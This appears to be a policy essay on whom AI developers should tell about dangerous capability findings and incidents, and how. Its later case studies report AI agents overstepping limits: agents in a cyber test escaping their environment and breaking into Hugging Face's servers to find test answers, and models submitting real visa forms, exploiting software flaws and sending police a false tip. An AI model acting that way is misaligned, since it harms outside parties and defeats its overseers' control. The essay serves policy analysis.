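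Older laws cover some of the consequences. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every state requires companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. But these laws protect investors, customers and the people whose data leaked. A test result showing that a model can design a toxin may affect none of them, and Merken and Scarcella conclude that the developer may have no clear obligation to disclose it.

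The law had changed little by early December. President Trump had announced a pact with AI companies, one of several voluntary federal arrangements. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, according to surveys cited in the Financial Times article that Uuk summarises. Their win may improve the prospects for legislation, but bills that the outgoing Congress does not pass by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

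### What the federal proposals would require

One bill before Congress in September would have required companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models, such as attempts to evade human oversight. It would have covered much of what the state laws miss, because a model can try to evade oversight without hurting anyone. But it would not have covered biological capabilities, because a capability is not a behaviour and a model can answer questions about pathogens without evading oversight. A separate Senate proposal would let the Commerce Secretary seek evidence that companies are taking precautions, but officials would get this information only if they asked for it.

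Anthropic's draft bill comes closer to requiring a threshold notice. Politico obtained the confidential text, and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) summarises it. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models. If an evaluator found that a model could cause harm on roughly the scale in California's definition, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control, the evaluator would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge to stop the release.

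Most importantly, the evaluator makes the report, so a developer could not avoid disclosure by deciding that its own evidence was incomplete. The trigger is also what a model could do, so nobody has to be hurt first. However, the 72 hours start only when the assessment ends, and a periodic assessment could miss something the developer's staff discovered after the evaluators left. The bill would also have to specify whether evaluators judge a model with or without its safeguards. If they judged it with safeguards, a well-guarded model could pass without a report, and the dispute over "unmitigated" would start again in federal law.

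Anthropic proposed placing this duty on evaluators eight months after it deleted its own promise to notify the government. The two positions are compatible, since a company may prefer a rule that also binds its competitors. But the draft does not prevent Anthropic from restoring its promise in the meantime.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) separates two kinds of disclosure. Companies would have to report "defined critical incidents". They would use protected channels to share vulnerabilities, warning signals and near misses (events that could easily have become incidents). Microsoft also wants mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Officials would then discover a dangerous ability themselves, whatever the developer thought of its safeguards. How early they discovered it would depend on when testing began, and they might never test a model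 that a company used only internally.

Definitions will matter a great deal whichever approach Congress prefers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills with foreign laws and company policies up to June 2026. It found growing agreement on the broad outline but continuing disagreement on key definitions and scope, which have obstructed legislation before. The states have already agreed to accept compliance with a federal rule if its incident reporting is at least as strict as theirs. New York would still want copies of the incident reports, and Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits.

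## Which government authority should be told

Google's disclosure clause does not specify which government authorities are "appropriate", and Anthropic's old clause did not name an office either. The EU and the three states specify by law who receives reports, but a developer that wants to report a capability finding to the US federal government has to choose among several bodies with different skills and interests.

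The choice of authority should depend on what the report is for. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) recommends tying the rules on cyber incident reports to the public purposes they serve, and the same approach works here. A report meant to get hospital software repaired should go to an authority that can reach hospitals and software makers, while one meant to check a developer's safeguards should go to an authority whose staff know how to attack such safeguards.

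### Four tests

An appropriate authority can understand the report, keep it secret, act on it, and be trusted not to misuse it.

To understand a report, an authority needs staff who can tell a strong test from a weak one. An official who reads that a model scored 90% on a virology test should know to ask whether the developer counted refusals as correct answers, as OpenAI did with Astra.

Secrecy requires secure computers, a small circle of readers and, usually, an exemption from public records laws.

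An authority can act on a report if it can control the developer, for example by delaying a release, or reduce the danger, for example by buying vaccines or getting a flaw repaired. It also has to act in time. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Once a dangerous model exists, it may be impossible to prove that every copy is gone. Barnett is writing about governments that want to halt AI development, a far bigger step than answering a notice, but an agency that can only act after release has the same problem.

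A developer's trust in an agency depends more on what else the agency does than on the character of its officials. An agency could use a reported capability as a weapon, cite the report in a lawsuit against the developer, or raise it in contract negotiations.

These qualities often conflict. An intelligence agency is good at keeping secrets but may struggle to warn a hospital's IT staff, who have no security clearance. An authority that can block a release can act decisively on bad news, but that power also gives a company a reason to withhold the news.

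### How the existing bodies compare

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. Federal guidance from October 2026 appears to give it a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In 2025 the Commerce Department made it the industry's main point of contact for testing, so it should understand a report better than most agencies would. There is also good reason to trust it, because NIST is neither a regulator of AI companies nor a military agency.

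CAISI's main weakness is that it cannot delay a release or order a repair. It also depends on companies for access to their models. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* describes the same dependence in a recent executive order on AI security, under which developers volunteer their models for testing before release. It is unclear what companies give up and get in return, which raises doubts about whether the voluntary approach will work.

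The UK AI Security Institute has similar strengths and the same weakness. It has tested frontier models for three years but cannot stop a release. With Astra, it ran out of time to finish its tests, which shows that understanding a model takes time as well as expertise. The institute can pass a warning to Britain's cyber defenders, but it has no authority over American hospitals or power companies. Its independence from the US government may be an advantage for a US developer in a dispute with Washington.

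The National Security Agency (NSA) is probably the best of these bodies at keeping secrets, and it now has a Super Intelligence Security Center ("super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI). However, it has a conflict of interest because it handles both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity (NSA, 2026). If a developer reported that an unreleased model had found a way into a widely used phone system, the agency's defenders would want the manufacturer to repair the flaw, while its spies might want to use it first. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws or keep them secret, but a developer that reports one has no say in the result.

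The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does not have this conflict, because its job is to help the operators of power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure defend themselves, but it lacks authority. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring these operators to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, but the rule to implement it was still waiting for White House review in November 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). A separate law gives legal protections to companies that voluntarily share cyber threat information, but Byte Back (2026) reported in February that Congress had extended it only until 30 September. A company deciding whether to share sensitive results needs protection that lasts longer than a few months.

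None of these bodies could do much about a biological threat on its own. CAISI might confirm that a model can help a novice make a pathogen, but a health agency would have to buy the diagnostic tests. Therefore, no single recipient is best for every kind of finding.

### The federal arrangements of October 2026

On 4 October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Its first case, within days, involved an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form during a test. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*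 that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

The task force responded by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm quickly. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification. But no new law or rule supported the demand, and the task force did not discuss making any at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force builds on an accord that AI chief executives signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding".

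At the same meeting, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a reporting system. The system is supposed to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

A day later, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their own guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices include telling affected parties, the government and the public about incidents. An incident is broadly a significant action that nobody instructed an AI agent to take and that breaks the limits its operator set. The guidance also covers near misses. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes the document as the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing the environments in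 which developers test models.

The guidance counts an event as an incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. The NSA's press release describes incidents more narrowly, as actions "with real-world impacts". If an agent escaped its test environment but affected nothing outside it, the developer should report this under the guidance, but might conclude from the press release that it doesn't have to.

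A more serious gap is that neither the guidance nor the task force's demand clearly covers capability findings. If testers find that a model can design a pathogen, the model has done what they asked, so there has been no incident or near miss. Michael's system might cover the finding under "other problems", depending on how he designs it. A developer that promises to tell the government when a model reaches a threshold currently gets little help from these arrangements in deciding whom to tell.

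The task force also has mixed results on the four tests. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, runs the intelligence community, so it should be able to protect a report. On understanding, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) raised doubts about its expertise and noted that CISA had no place in the project, although CISA co-wrote the guidance less than two weeks later. The task force's ability to act depends on agreement among Cabinet factions that *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes as fiercely divided. Trust is also a problem because one of the task force's leaders heads the FTC, which can sue companies for misrepresenting the safety of their products.

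The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle advanced AI, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That period ends on 12 February 2027. In early December, the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Auditors may find things that officials should know, but they do not replace a government office that receives reports.

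### A central office that passes reports on

Under a 2024 proposal, developers would not have to choose which agency to tell. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, by O'Brien, Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, adapts a practice from software security in which someone who finds a flaw reports it privately so that others can repair it before criminals learn of it. A dual-use capability is one that people can use for good or harm, such as finding flaws in software.

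In this process, a "finder", such as a developer or an outside tester, discovers the capability and reports it to a "coordinator", a central office in the US government. The coordinator decides which reports are serious and passes those to "defenders", the agencies or companies that can investigate further or reduce the danger. A report on a model that finds software flaws might go to CISA and the affected software makers, while a report on pathogens might go to health and biodefence officials. Finders could report voluntarily or because a law required it.

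The coordinator would have to keep reports secret and understand them well enough to sort them, but it would not need to pass every test itself because it could leave the action to others. It could also notice patterns that no single developer would see, such as three companies reaching the same threshold within two months.

A central office can also limit how many people hold a report. Suppose, for illustration, that each office holding a report has an independent 2% chance of leaking it. If a developer wrote to five agencies because it was unsure which was appropriate, the risk of a leak would be 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵). If it wrote to a coordinator that forwarded the report to the two agencies able to act, three offices would hold it and the risk would be 5.9%. But a coordinator would hold every company's reports, making it a more attractive target for spies. If its own chance of a leak were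 6%, the total risk would be 9.7%, slightly higher than if the developer had written to all five agencies.

Routing a report through a coordinator also takes time, and the coordinator could misjudge the report and leave the right agency uninformed. In an emergency, a developer should be able to contact that agency directly and send the coordinator a copy.

The arrangements of October 2026 have some of these parts, but no agency is clearly at the centre. Michael is designing one channel, while the guidance provides for sharing information with NIST, the NSA and CISA. Hoefer argues that the two differ in scope, since the task force is interested in all kinds of incidents and the guidance covers only cases in which the model itself crosses a boundary. That is a fair reading, but an agent that broke into another company's systems on its own initiative would fall under both. Unless the agencies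 agree on who passes reports to whom, a developer could tell one of them in good faith and leave the others uninformed.

### How ready the government is

Even a well-chosen authority needs a plan for acting on a developer's warning. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith et al., 2024) examined the federal government's ability to detect and respond to three threats: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a model's weights, and users bypassing a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. It identified critical gaps in detection and noted that the government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks.

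The results are informed judgements rather than measurements, because they come from writing plausible scenarios and asking how the government would cope. In the loss-of-control scenario, some company employees are worried and could warn the government, but they do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. A promise to inform "appropriate" authorities would not have solved that problem.

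The government has since made progress on several of their ten recommendations, though often in a weaker form.

| Recommendation in 2024 | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government auditors inside AI companies | Six companies are to hire outside auditors themselves |
| A hotline staffed by people trained in AI emergencies | Michael has the job of designing a reporting system |
| A unit for AI emergencies | A White House task force with 120 days to settle the government's approach |
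| Emergency drills | Federal guidance advises companies to hold drills |
| Clear responsibilities for each agency | The task force, NIST, the NSA and CISA all have a part in reporting |

The difference in the first row matters most for disclosure. A government auditor who saw a worrying result could tell colleagues in government the same day, but an auditor paid by the company may need the company's permission to tell them, depending on the contract.

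Planning for AI incidents has moved slowly. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to existing incident response plans. Ten months later, NIST held a workshop on the subject with more than 400 participants, at which Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, were still outlining the problem. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the resulting report in November, lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to test models more rigorously for security threats, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026).

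A government's lack of readiness is a reason to report early, since officials who are still writing their plans need more time. Developers also shouldn't assume that sending a notice has reduced the danger, because a report to Washington may currently reach people who understand it but have no agreed procedure for using it.

### When the recipient is also an opponent

A recipient can do well on the other tests and still do badly on trust. The Pentagon, for example, has technical staff, secure systems and the means to respond to a serious cyber attack, but it is in court against Anthropic.

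The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Two days later, the task force assigned Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design the reporting system.

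The Pentagon buys AI models, can exclude suppliers, and is Anthropic's opponent in a lawsuit. It could use a safety report differently in each role. As a military customer, it might want the dangerous capability described in the report for itself. The officials who approve suppliers might exclude a company because it honestly reported a flaw.

In the lawsuit, the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A useful report on a dangerous capability would describe mitigations such as refusal training. These are ways of influencing the model, so the government's lawyers could cite them to support their case.

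This is a risk, and the case does not prove that it has happened. The designation grew out of a disagreement over contract terms, not a safety report Anthropic had volunteered. In August, a federal court in California found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Companies therefore have some legal protection, though the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Anthropic also reported the visa applications during the dispute, but officials could have found those anyway in the State Department's own system, whereas a company could much more easily keep quiet about a test result on an unreleased model.

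Friendly relations with a developer can also distort how a department handles a report. A department that relies on the developer's model for daily work may be slow to act on bad news about it, particularly if that would mean switching the model off.

The Pentagon needs to know about dangers in models that it or its adversaries may use, but it would be better for developers to report first to a civilian body. That body could pass on what the military needs, under rules against using the report in procurement or litigation. US aviation has long had a similar arrangement. Pilots send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration, which does. CAISI could fill this role for AI, although it would need legal backing to refuse a request from a more powerful department.

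### Whether to tell other countries

The Seoul commitments mention developers' home governments, but Google DeepMind's home government is ambiguous because the company is based in London and its parent company is in California. Google's clause does not specify whether the appropriate authority is British, American or both.

The case for telling several governments is that the danger crosses borders. A model that can break into common software threatens hospitals in Canada as much as those in the United States, and a developer usually releases its model in many countries at once. Wasil and colleagues recommend preparing ways to quickly alert other countries to an AI emergency. Foreign officials may also have better testers, or fewer conflicts with the company, than officials in the developer's own country.

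However, telling more governments increases the risk of leaks, and their intelligence services might want the capability for themselves. A developer's home government may also object to the company sharing security information abroad. The company could leave the decision to its home government, but then allies would learn only what that government chose to pass on, perhaps after it had used the information itself. For most findings, a reasonable compromise would be to send the full report to the home government and trusted foreign testers, and a short warning without technical details to other countries that need to prepare.

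Anthropic's Mythos models provide a partial test. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic wrote at the time that it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive cyber capabilities with US officials. The Pentagon had already taken action against the company by then, so the dispute had not cut off contact with the rest of the government. The UK AI Security Institute published its own evaluation of the model later that month, which shows that British officials had access to it, but not that they heard about it before the announcement. The evidence of an advance briefing is therefore firm only for the United States, although the software that Mythos could attack was used all over the world.

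## Why a promise to tell only the government may be weaker

Google's disclosure clause is a government-only promise, meaning that it includes no promise to inform anyone else.

A promise to tell only the government can be weaker than a broader one because the information reaches fewer people who could act on it, and because outsiders cannot tell whether the company has kept its promise. Fixing one problem would not necessarily fix the other. If Google published the date of every notice it sent to a government but not the contents, outsiders would have some evidence that it kept its promise, but hospitals and rival developers would learn almost nothing. If a government office published an anonymous warning that some company's model could now help a novice make a pathogen, everyone could learn of the danger, but outsiders would not know which company had reported it.

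### A notice nobody can check

If Google told a federal agency tomorrow that a model had reached the CCL for cyber attacks, the public would see exactly what it would see if Google told nobody. Silence therefore carries no information. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a company's best model has reached a threshold this year, and an 80% chance that the company would report it if so. With secret notices, hearing nothing leaves their estimate at 50%. If the company had promised to announce each notice, hearing nothing would lower the estimate to about 17%:

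(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17

Outsiders can check a promise to publish by looking for the document. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including assessments of the danger of losing control of a model. Whether or not OpenAI broke the law, the Midas Project did not need an inside source to make this accusation.

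A company can largely answer this objection without revealing anything dangerous. It could publish a receipt, such as "On 10 February we sent a notice under our safety policy to the Commerce Department." The agency could publish a yearly count of the notices it receives. But a receipt proves only that the company sent one notice. An auditor with access to the company's records would be needed to catch a finding the company never reported. Google's clause doesn't require a receipt, a count or an audit.

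Officials may also publish what they know. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). But those actions occurred in the institute's own test, so the report is weak evidence of what officials would do with information a company gave them in confidence.

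### Officials who do not act

A government-only promise depends on one recipient. If the office that gets the notice cannot delay a release, or wants to use the capability, the warning may go no further.

In TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (October 2024), policy analyst Dean Ball and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo warned that knowledge of highly capable systems might stay within AI companies and "perhaps, the upper echelon of the American government". They considered this a power imbalance incompatible with a republic. On that view, a promise to tell only the government would do little to correct the imbalance, because a few officials would know, but voters still would not. Ball and Kokotajlo shared this concern even though they had disagreed about SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had just vetoed.

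Warning people outside government can be useful even though, as defenders of confidential notices can point out, they have even less power over a developer than the government does. Neither a hospital nor a rival can order Google to withhold a model, but a hospital that has been warned can protect itself by repairing its own software without waiting for an official to act.

### Developers and firms that need the warning

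Other developers need to know because their own models may have the same ability or fault. In the weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic found its first three cases by scanning roughly 141,000 test transcripts, SecurityWeek reports. OpenAI's disclosure probably prompted the other companies to look, though the sequence doesn't prove it.

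The best reply is that a government can pass the warning on, and may be better placed to do so than the company. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, notes that sharing commercially sensitive information privately with competitors may raise concerns under competition law. A company can reduce these concerns by sharing only what is necessary or by going through a third party or a government process. Relying on the government works if officials recognise who needs the warning and send it promptly. Google's clause contains no request that they do so, and a government-only promise provides no other way for the warning to reach those people if officials fail.

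Firms and people at risk have the most direct use for a warning. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that Chris Krebs, a former director of CISA, urged security leaders to go to their boards after the Hugging Face incident. He wanted them to be able to say whether they could spot an AI operating inside their network and shut it down fast. A company can act on that advice without knowing how a particular attack worked. Private individuals could do much less with a warning about biological weapons, though a maker of diagnostic tests might find it valuable.

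An early public warning can also help attackers. If a developer announces that its model has found a way into a popular phone system, criminals learn where to look before anyone has repaired the flaw. This is a good reason to tell the manufacturer privately and the public later, but it doesn't justify telling only officials, because the manufacturer has to write the repair.

### What publicity adds

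Public knowledge can also pressure a company in ways that a confidential notice cannot. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune (2026) described "significant pressure" on the company from security researchers, executives and others in the industry to share what it had learned. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, publicly asked OpenAI to release the details so others could study them, and to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen its AI safety law. Merken and Scarcella write that lawmakers had been debating stronger controls since the July disclosure.

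OpenAI had already said that it would share more, so the pressure may have affected only how much it published and when. Its request to California may also have had several motives, since a large company can afford to comply with new rules more easily than a small competitor. Still, a private notice to one agency seems unlikely to have produced the same debate.

Telling the public also has drawbacks. People tend to focus on the strangest story rather than the greatest danger, and a false alarm is harder to correct after millions of people have read it. A company may even benefit from announcing that its model is dangerously powerful, because customers will learn how capable it is. Officials who receive a confidential report can ask for the evidence before they react. These drawbacks are reasons to state clearly how certain a finding is, and sometimes to wait for better evidence before publishing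 it, but they don't justify withholding it from the public forever.

### What only a government can do

In other respects a promise to tell the government is stronger than a promise to tell anyone else, because officials can compel a company to act in ways that newspapers, researchers and rival companies cannot. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models completely (Kahn, 2026). The White House later told OpenAI to pause the release of more powerful models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

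The June episode also supports the case for a wider audience. The government acted very quickly on a concern about a capability that Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5. Anthropic replied that other models, some of them open-source, could do the same. A journalist told PBS that many cybersecurity experts who had seen the researchers' report considered the government's response an overreaction. Officials who hear about one model from one source may not know how it compares with others. Independent experts can tell them, but only if the experts have seen the evidence.

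Officials can also demand information that a company has left out. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after a series of incidents with its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). In November he sued the company, saying that a lack of safeguards had led to the Hugging Face hack, as CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports. Both steps came after OpenAI had told the public about the intrusion, so publicity and official power can reinforce each other.

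A developer can give a government details that would be dangerous to publish, and can do so sooner than it could tell the public. Suppose a developer finds on 1 March that its model can break into a common type of hospital software, and the manufacturer needs until 15 April to repair the flaw. The developer can tell a secure government office on 2 March. If it had to tell everyone at once, it might have to wait six weeks.

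These arguments strongly support telling the government first and giving it the most detail, but they do not support telling only the government. In the example, the developer could inform officials and the manufacturer on 2 March, warn hospitals in general terms a few days later, and publish a fuller account after the repair. A company that promised all of this would keep all the advantages of a confidential notice.

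### Dangerous details and commercial secrets

Whether it is safe to promise to tell people outside government as well depends mainly on what the company would disclose. The Seoul commitments let companies withhold information if sharing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, and increased risk is the better reason.

The danger usually lies in revealing a method, such as a laboratory protocol or a working attack, that could help a criminal directly. The statement that a model has crossed a threshold for biological weapons contains no instructions. Ball and Kokotajlo therefore propose that a developer tell the public when it first observes that a model has reached a major new capability, as defined in the developer's own safety plan, but not how it achieved the capability.

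Publicly announcing that a model has reached a risk threshold can cause harm, even without further details. A hostile government might try harder to steal the model once it knew the model existed, and a rival might invest more in an approach once it knew that somebody had succeeded with it. An announcement brings these reactions forward by only weeks if the model will soon go on sale, but it may reveal something outsiders would not otherwise have learned for a long time if the company intends to keep the model to itself. However, voters and experts would also know least about such a model without an announcement.

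Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to tell only the government. Belfield accepts that competitors could learn a company's release dates and costs from its training plans, but would weigh that loss against the benefit to society in each case. Some supposed secrets are already partly public. For example, a large computing cluster is hard to hide because satellite images can show its power supply. Companies have also called their training data commercially sensitive, while critics allege that openness would reveal copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is protecting commercial secrets or avoiding lawsuits.

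Ball and Kokotajlo suggest that the federal AI Safety Institute, since renamed, could protect the company by publishing the finding without naming the developer. But with perhaps five companies capable of reaching a given threshold, a random guess would identify the developer one time in five, and a well-informed competitor would do better. Anonymity would also bring back the problem of checking whether companies keep their promises, because nobody could tell which of the five had reported and which had stayed silent. Anonymity might be worth accepting for a short period, with the developer named when the model is released.

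### Dividing the information

Kolt and colleagues would sort a developer's information into three categories: development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. Only government would receive details of development and deployment, such as training methods, current and planned training runs, and usage statistics. Government, other developers and independent experts would all receive the other two categories. Evidence that a model has a dangerous capability belongs to the risks category, so telling only the government about a threshold finding would not be enough under this scheme.

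Developers would receive information only if they contributed some, which would give them a reason to take part. But this would withhold warnings from companies that refuse to join, which may be the ones with the weakest safeguards. An urgent warning about a shared flaw should probably go to those companies anyway.

Independent experts would have to protect sensitive material, know a relevant field well, and be good at looking for weaknesses. They would also advise officials on what to ask developers for, which partly answers the objection that a government may not understand a report.

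The boundaries between the categories are hard to draw. An alignment technique, which makes a model behave as its developer intends, can be both a safety measure and a commercial advantage. Kolt and colleagues offer examples from cybersecurity and biosecurity instead of a precise definition, so a company could classify an awkward finding as development information and send it only to the government. Their scheme also has no separate place for incident victims or the general public.

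Belfield divides information between the public and trusted actors such as home governments, with disclosure starting before training. A company could disclose when it expects to begin and end the training run, how much computing power and what kinds of data it will use, and whether it expects the model to approach a risk threshold. It could also name the teams that will test the model and say how many weeks they will have. It could tell the public that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, but give the exact security level and measures only to officials.

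The recipients can check some of these figures against each other. At the chip speed used in the earlier example, 50,000 chips running for 58 days perform about 10²⁶ operations. If a company reported those chips and dates but only 10²⁵ operations, an official could see that the figures were inconsistent. When the model comes out, anyone who had seen the original plan could also check whether the outside testers got the weeks they were promised. Belfield leaves many of the harder decisions open. For example, he says that the benefits and drawbacks of showing the public a company's forecast of a model's capabilities need weighing.

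Ball and Kokotajlo propose the most disclosure to the public. Companies would announce new capabilities and publish the goals they train their models to follow. They would also publish redacted safety cases so that outside scientists could criticise them. No regulator would have to approve the safety cases.

Taken together, the three proposals suggest that each audience needs something different.

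| Recipient | What it needs | What it can do with it | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | the finding, test design and results, safeguards, forecasts | delay a release, prepare public services, warn others | the most sensitive attack details, which officials can inspect at the company |
| Other developers | the ability or fault, and how to test for it | check and protect their own models | training methods and business plans |
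| Independent experts | test design, results, and evidence on safeguards | find mistakes and compare models | trade secrets they do not need for the review |
| Affected parties | which of their systems are at risk, since when, and how to repair them | fix flaws, replace passwords, warn customers | information about other victims |
| The public | that a model reached a threshold, the type of harm, and whom the company has told | judge the company, press for new rules, take general precautions | methods and unrepaired flaws |

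The row for the public is the easiest to satisfy because a few sentences would be enough. OpenAI's August announcement that it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability in Astra contained roughly this much.

### The Hugging Face incident

Two incidents in 2026 show who benefits from a disclosure. They are only indirect evidence about threshold notices, because they involved models' actions rather than findings about their capabilities.

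In July, OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of several models with some safeguards switched off. Agents running on these models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to the test. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

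KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, advised users to replace their access tokens. By then the company had also informed law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model it was or whose.

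OpenAI read the announcement and contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert on 19 July. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, compared findings with Hugging Face, and realised that both companies were probably investigating the same event. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) published a notice saying it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened and what models could now do.

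It is much less clear what the government knew. On 23 July The National (2026) reported that it had asked the FBI whether OpenAI had disclosed the matter to federal authorities. The FBI declined to comment, and neither OpenAI nor the White House cyber office had answered. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* describes the White House as monitoring the incident, but only after OpenAI's public notice. LawAI, which studies AI law, found it "far from clear" that existing incident-reporting laws required a report. OpenAI may have briefed officials promptly, but if that had been its only promise, journalists who asked the company and these agencies two days later could not have found out whether it had kept that promise.

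The incident also provides an unusual argument for telling the public. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it did not know that OpenAI was involved, so it could not have warned OpenAI privately. A confidential report to the police would have reached OpenAI only if the police had guessed whom to ask. The public announcement did reach OpenAI, the one company that held the rest of the evidence. OpenAI might have connected the credentials to the intrusion anyway once it found them, but because of the announcement, it already knew that an intrusion had happened.

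OpenAI's disclosure came after the attack had ended, but it helped Hugging Face confirm the source and complete its investigation. OpenAI also privately told the maker of the affected internal software about the flaws OpenAI's models had found, and said it would notify the owners of other services where the models had used exposed accounts. Separating public facts from private details worked reasonably well because the public notice didn't need to explain how to exploit the flaws.

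An earlier disclosure might have done more. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to unexpected activity by agents in a cyber test, but the staff decided not to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, reported the flaw to the service's maker on 6 July, and resumed testing the next day. A duty to report near misses could have brought in outsiders five days before the intrusion at Hugging Face began. Nobody knew then that Hugging Face would be the target, so OpenAI could hardly have warned the company. But an independent expert might have asked whether it was safe to resume the tests. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

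### Anthropic's disclosures in October

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions its models had taken on outside websites, including those of federal, state and local agencies. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), some models had submitted forms they should not have, exploited basic software flaws, or got around restrictions on public data. These cases included the visa applications.

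In another case, a model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and left the fields for a name and contact details empty. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates the tip to 18 July, citing a local television station, and says it does not seem to have diverted police resources.

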